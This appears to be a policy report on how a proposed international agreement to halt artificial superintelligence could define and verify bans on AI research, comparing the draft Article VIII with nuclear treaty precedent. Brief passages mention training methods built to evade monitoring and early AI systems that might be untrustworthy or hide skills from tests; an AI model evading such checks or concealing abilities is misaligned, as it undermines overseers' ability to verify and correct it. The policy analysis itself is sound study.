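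An AI researcher who publishes a better training method reduces the number of chips that everyone else needs to train an equally capable model. Nuclear weapons research reduces the material needed for a bomb much less. A physicist who calculates how a warhead would perform still needs several kilograms of plutonium to build one, and so does everyone who reads the calculation. The NPT's members could tolerate some doubt about which research was prohibited because inspectors were counting the material, but under an AI agreement, research would change how many chips the inspectors had to count.

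The draft permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Whether research meets that condition may be hard to judge in advance. The transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation, which looks like a particular application. A regulator at the time would have had little reason to stop them.

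A much broader version of the research article appears as *Article VIII* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of ASI. It restricts any improvement to the methods used to create the most advanced models that would make AI more capable or make its "development, deployment, or use" more efficient. It also covers training methods for consumer hardware and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and it has no exemption for particular applications. The web version is undated, so it is unclear whether the drafters later narrowed or widened the rules. The broad version is easier to apply, since nobody has to decide whether an improvement is "significant" or "dramatic". But it would also restrict an engineer who found a way to train a customer service chatbot that used less electricity to answer questions.

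The narrower version also has a gap. In their notes, Scher and colleagues say the ban should cover better algorithms for running a finished model as well as for training one, but the first item in Article VIII mentions only training. Research on better harnesses therefore seems to fall outside the list. But the word "includes" introduces the list, so a regulator could still argue that the ban covers such work.

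### Who moves the boundary

The agreement's technical body would have a Research Controls division, with a representative from each party. The division would classify restricted research as either prohibited or controlled, with controlled work allowed to continue under monitoring. It would also answer researchers' questions and could revise the categories. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the boundary immediately, under the same thirty-day rule that applies to the training limits.

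Under Article VIII, the body changes the categories through the procedure in Article III, but Article III's list of articles covered by the ordinary procedure omits Article VIII. Only the emergency power mentions research. The omission is probably an oversight, and adding Article VIII to the list would correct it.

No such division exists under the NPT. Australia had to ask two friendly governments what "manufacture" meant, and their answers did not bind anybody else. Under the AI draft, a laboratory could ask an official body whether an experiment was allowed before starting it. However, officials could move the boundary overnight and make a half-finished project illegal. Article IX requires each country to punish restricted research but has no provision for work that was lawful when it began. It does require a secure way to report accidental discoveries, which suggests that the drafters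 expect some people to do restricted research unintentionally.

The ban on helping others is also wider than the NPT's. Parties may not assist prohibited research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues want this breadth because a company in one country can hire somebody in another who operates chips in a third, and they think each government should be responsible for its part.

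The draft allows medium-sized training runs (above 10²² operations) to use only techniques on an approved "whitelist", whereas such lists usually name what is banned. Any method invented later is therefore forbidden until the technical body accepts it. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in the training code, they would also have evidence that somebody had done restricted research.

### How inspectors could look for forbidden research

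In June 2026 Scher returned to how governments could check compliance. The candidates for restriction are much the same as in the draft: research on the most advanced models, research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, decentralized training methods and possibly chip design. Scher treats the exact boundary as a separate question, partly so that the proposed methods could also work for other agreements.

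The two questions are hard to separate, as Scher partly acknowledges. If a treaty banned all new training, software could monitor chips' power and memory use for the pattern of a training run. But if it banned only training experiments that might lead to significant improvements, the same readings would not show whether an experiment was forbidden. Scher expects most realistic definitions to be like the second, which is harder to verify.

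The paper lists 28 possible methods, a few of which prevent violations rather than detect them.

| Target | Methods | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, international search warrants | AI research needs few chips and leaves little else to find |
| Declared organizations that might break the rules | 12 | AI review of computer code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans | The effects of research are hard to predict |
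| Chips that inspectors know about | 5 | Checking training code for new methods, screening the work that models do | Hidden chips escape |
| The spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | Guarding algorithms, and AI systems that can do research | An algorithmic secret can be very small |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find secret projects. The SEC, the American financial regulator, already pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared organizations, Scher prefers automated checks that report only possible violations, so that inspectors do not have to read a company's trade secrets. Checking the code used on large, monitored groups of chips is also promising, because a team that secretly invented a better algorithm would want to use it on the biggest machines available, where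 inspectors could find it.

But small experiments could easily escape notice. Scher cites a study of two advanced models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half of the new methods behind them took fewer than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, to develop. The draft agreement lets people keep up to 16 outside monitored facilities, so much important research could take place below its limit. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas worked at a larger scale. It is not publicly known how much a shortage of chips holds back the most advanced research.

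The small number of experts would help inspectors. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, and guesses that making the research a crime would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Scher calls this guess speculative, and it assumes that people do the research. If AI systems could do it, a secret project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and would have no employees to become whistleblowers. But people would object less to constant surveillance of a computer program than of a scientist.

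Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban. The paper also warns that governments could misuse some of the methods to suppress lawful research or political opposition. The list of 28 methods may make verification look easier than it is, because several of the most useful ones are unfinished or work only on chips that inspectors have already found.

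### Four rules applied to seven activities

The history of the NPT suggests three rules for deciding which research to forbid, and the AI drafts add a fourth:

1. **Purpose:** research is forbidden if facts show that the people doing it are trying to create ASI. This follows the 1968 American test for "manufacture".
2. **Single-use component:** research is forbidden if its product could only have relevance to ASI, which also follows the 1968 test.
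3. **Named list:** research is forbidden or needs permission if the text names it. Section T of the Iran deal worked this way, and the entries below use the November 2025 draft as the list.
4. **Likely effect:** research is forbidden if it would probably bring ASI materially closer, whatever its purpose.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, defines an "algorithmic improvement" by its effects, such as a reduction in the computing resources needed.

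The verdicts in the table are this report's own application of the four rules, not the drafters', and several are open to argument. Interpretability means research into what happens inside a trained model, and safety evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour.

| Activity | Purpose | Single-use component | Named list | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden if the developer seeks ASI | Allowed | Forbidden | Depends on the size |
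| A much more efficient training algorithm | Depends on the inventor's aim | Allowed | Restricted | Forbidden |
| Decentralized training methods | Usually allowed | Allowed, with one possible exception | Restricted if they could put ASI development beyond monitoring | Disputed |
| Design of better AI chips | Usually allowed | Allowed | Restricted | Disputed |
| AI systems that do AI research | Forbidden if the developer seeks ASI | Probably allowed | Not named | Forbidden |
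| Interpretability work | Usually allowed | Allowed | Not named | Usually allowed |
| Safety evaluation | Usually allowed | Allowed | Not named, and the training limits allow exemptions | Usually allowed |

**Large training runs** show why the drafters preferred a numerical limit to a rule based on likely effect. Between 50 and 100 existing models had already used more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. One more model of that size, trained by familiar methods, would hardly bring ASI closer, so an effect-based rule might allow it. A run far larger than any before it could bring ASI much closer, but experts would disagree about where between these two sizes the danger begins. The draft's limit forbids both, which avoids that dispute but also bans some models that are probably harmless.

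**Training algorithms** are hard to regulate because small improvements add up. Suppose 22 research papers each cut the number of operations needed by 5 per cent. None of them is "dramatic", but together they reduce the number to less than a third of what it was, which is about a year of progress at the recent rate. A regulator who judged each paper separately would approve all 22, while one who counted the cumulative effect would have to ban papers that each made very little difference. Under the draft's controlled category, officials could let minor work continue under monitoring and stop it once the total became worrying. But published improvements are hard to reverse, because thousands of people may already have read them.

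**Decentralized training** spreads one training run over many separate groups of chips. A university might use it to pool the machines on several campuses, but it also makes training runs harder for inspectors to find. The nearest nuclear equivalent would be a way to enrich uranium in ordinary buildings without leaving traces. It is doubtful that such research "materially advances" toward ASI, because decentralized training does not make a model more intelligent and may be slower. A rule based only on progress toward ASI would therefore not address the problem, which is why the drafters gave Article VIII a second ground for restricting research, that it undermines verification.

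The possible exception in the second column is a method "specifically optimized" to evade the training limits. This is the closest thing in the draft to a single-use component, because it is hard to think of a lawful reason to want one. But someone still has to decide what the method was optimized for, and its inventor could say it was meant for cheap hardware.

The case for restricting **chip design** is weaker than the case for restricting algorithms. Scher and colleagues argue that more efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide. They also admit that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. But a chip design, unlike an algorithm, has to be manufactured before it can be used, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Other articles of the draft already place those companies' factories under monitoring and allow a cap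 on their output. An agreement that enforced these controls could probably leave more design work unrestricted.

**AI systems that do AI research** may be the most important omission from the list. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research, and rely mainly on the training limits to prevent it. But a better harness could get more research out of an existing model without any training. If the model then discovered a much better training method, the person running it would have done restricted research, but the discovery would already exist.

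LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes that the United States open China's access to the world's chip supply if China agrees to directly ban recursive self-improvement, which usually means AI systems improving themselves or building their successors. Naming the activity would close the gap in the November draft but require another definition, because a programmer whose AI assistant corrects one line of training code is already using AI to improve AI. A sensible ban would have to apply to systems that choose and carry out experiments with little human direction.

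Such a system is closer to a single-use product than most AI methods, but it could still work on medicine or ordinary software, and safety researchers would like to use it too. Scher suggests looking at the model instead. An agreement might limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and require a low score on tests of AI research skill. But a low score would not prove that the model lacks the skill, because nobody can yet show that a model is unable to do something.

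Interpretability research is harmless by most standards, since it is usually done to find out why a model behaves as it does. It is not on the list, and Article VIII restricts only research that would materially advance progress toward ASI or undermine verification. But engineers who learn why a model fails may also learn how to train a better one, and a study that identified useless parts of a model could make the next one cheaper to train. A reasonable rule would leave the field unrestricted except for requiring review of results that point to a better training method.

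**Safety evaluation** has a similar overlap. Testers have to get a model's best performance to find out whether it is dangerous, and in the process they may invent prompts or harnesses that make it more useful to everyone. Scher and colleagues expect the technical body to track such discoveries. But a ban on evaluation would defeat the agreement, because the body must test models to decide whether its limits are low enough. Sweden's research on protection against nuclear weapons raised the same difficulty.

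### Proving a company's purpose

A government that wanted to prove an AI company's purpose could begin with the company's public statements. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Scher and colleagues, many laboratories have a stated goal of building AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. Purpose is harder to prove in nuclear cases because states that want nuclear weapons usually hide the fact. The dispute over Iran's detonators, for example, is largely about why Iran made them.

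A company's announced goal is of limited help in applying the 1968 test, because the test concerns the purpose of "a particular activity" and the goal applies to everything the company does. If the goal is enough, all of the company's research is forbidden, including its interpretability work. If each project needs separate evidence, the company can describe a new algorithm as a way to reduce its electricity bill, which may well be true. The goal also doesn't prove that the company has decided to build ASI. It may want an automated researcher without having made that decision, much as Australia once wanted to be able to build a bomb without having decided to build one.

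A purpose rule also treats identical research differently. Suppose a company that openly seeks ASI and a university group that wants cheaper translation software publish the same training algorithm. Only the company has the forbidden purpose, but any reader can use either paper to train a more capable model. This problem is smaller for nuclear weapons, because a design is of little use without fissile material. A purpose rule would also give companies a reason to stop announcing their aims, so evidence of their purpose would probably become scarcer.

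*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* rejects intent as the basis for a ban. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as people across most tasks.) The post argues that a rule defined by human extinction could apply only after the harm, and that laws on other serious hazards already impose liability for reaching a risky earlier stage, whatever anyone intended. It calls for clear thresholds and credits nuclear treaties with having banned concrete precursors. That description fits Section T, but not Article II of the NPT, which names no precursors.

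The post's objection to rules based on outcomes does not fully apply to a likely-effect rule, since officials could use one before any harm occurred. But they would have to predict the consequences of research, which Scher calls inherently difficult. The rule would work best for discoveries that resemble earlier ones, such as another improvement in training efficiency, where officials could measure the gain in a small experiment. It would be least useful for a new kind of AI, where a list is also least likely to help.

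The single-use rule is the least useful for AI, although it settles some of the easiest nuclear cases. An agreement that relied on it would forbid almost nothing, because AI researchers produce few things that have only one use. The algorithm that trains a dangerous model can also train a medical one, and the same chips can run both.

### Scientific freedom

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that a limit on computing power alone would fail. If training kept getting more efficient at the recent rate, ordinary home computers could eventually train a dangerous model, and governments would have to monitor them or give up. They regard this monitoring as morally undesirable even if it were possible. On this argument, restricting the work of a few thousand specialists now would avoid much wider surveillance later.

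The argument is strong if ASI would probably be catastrophic and algorithms would keep improving without a ban. Someone who doubts either claim has much less reason to accept limits on publishing and teaching. The drafters hope the rules would cause little damage outside AI, but admit that the rules might have to be "somewhat broad" within it, which would matter a great deal to students of machine learning.

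The US government has restricted private research before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone created it, even in a private laboratory. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a publication from revealing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on it. American export rules also restricted private work on cryptography until 1996.

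These examples show that governments can restrict research, but they are imperfect guides to AI. Nuclear weapons design was mostly government work from the start, whereas private companies and universities already know most of what an AI agreement would restrict. The cryptography rules are a closer match but less encouraging, since the techniques they restricted now protect ordinary online payments. The 1975 Asilomar conference may be a better precedent. Biologists there agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms and ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. They restricted particular experiments in their own field, which is easier to accept than giving an outside body the power to redefine the field.

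In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, tsvibt (2024) suggests that researchers who do other kinds of AI work would be less hostile to regulation if they could see that it did not affect them. tsvibt also asks how anyone would define "trying to write an AGI". The November draft helps researchers in medicine or robotics by naming their fields as permitted, but someone who studies learning algorithms in general would have to ask the Research Controls division whether their work was allowed.

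Another objection is that a repressive government could use compliance checks against people it dislikes. The draft would allow American and Chinese officials to interview researchers and let the technical body track where they work. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that succeeded in controlling ASI would give between one and ten people unprecedented power. They also propose narrow legal powers and openness about how governments use them. Their first reply does not answer the objection for a country where the government abuses the restrictions and ASI was never close. The safeguards matter more there, and the draft leaves most of them to national governments.

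### Research that could make AI safe

A halt could also delay the safety research needed to end it. The drafters want it to last until researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably act as people intend, and have years of successful results as evidence. Yet Article VIII does not expressly exempt alignment or interpretability work, and the fields it permits are all practical applications. A cautious university might avoid safety projects that involve changing how a model learns, because those are most likely to resemble restricted research.

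The text does protect some research. Researchers could keep studying existing models, and the technical body may exempt activities such as safety evaluation from the training limits, even for runs above 10²⁴ operations if it supervises them. In the drafters' outline of how an agreement might develop, countries use the time to work on alignment. The drafters clearly do not mean to stop safety research, so the missing exemption may be another gap in the drafting.

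Some people object that a long halt would prevent the most promising safety research, in which AI systems themselves do the work. OpenAI once had a team with this goal, and Anthropic has one now. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems might be unable to solve hard safety problems quickly, while systems capable enough to do so might already be dangerous. The early systems might also be untrustworthy, and people would be relying on their advice to make more powerful ones safe. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now, but call it "an irresponsible gamble".

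That reply is a reason not to build more capable systems for the purpose. It does not rule out using existing ones under supervision, which the controlled category seems well suited to cover. An explicit exemption for safety research would also help, but it would have to be conditional, because a company could describe much of its ordinary development as alignment work. Making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, is a safety goal that also makes the model a better product.
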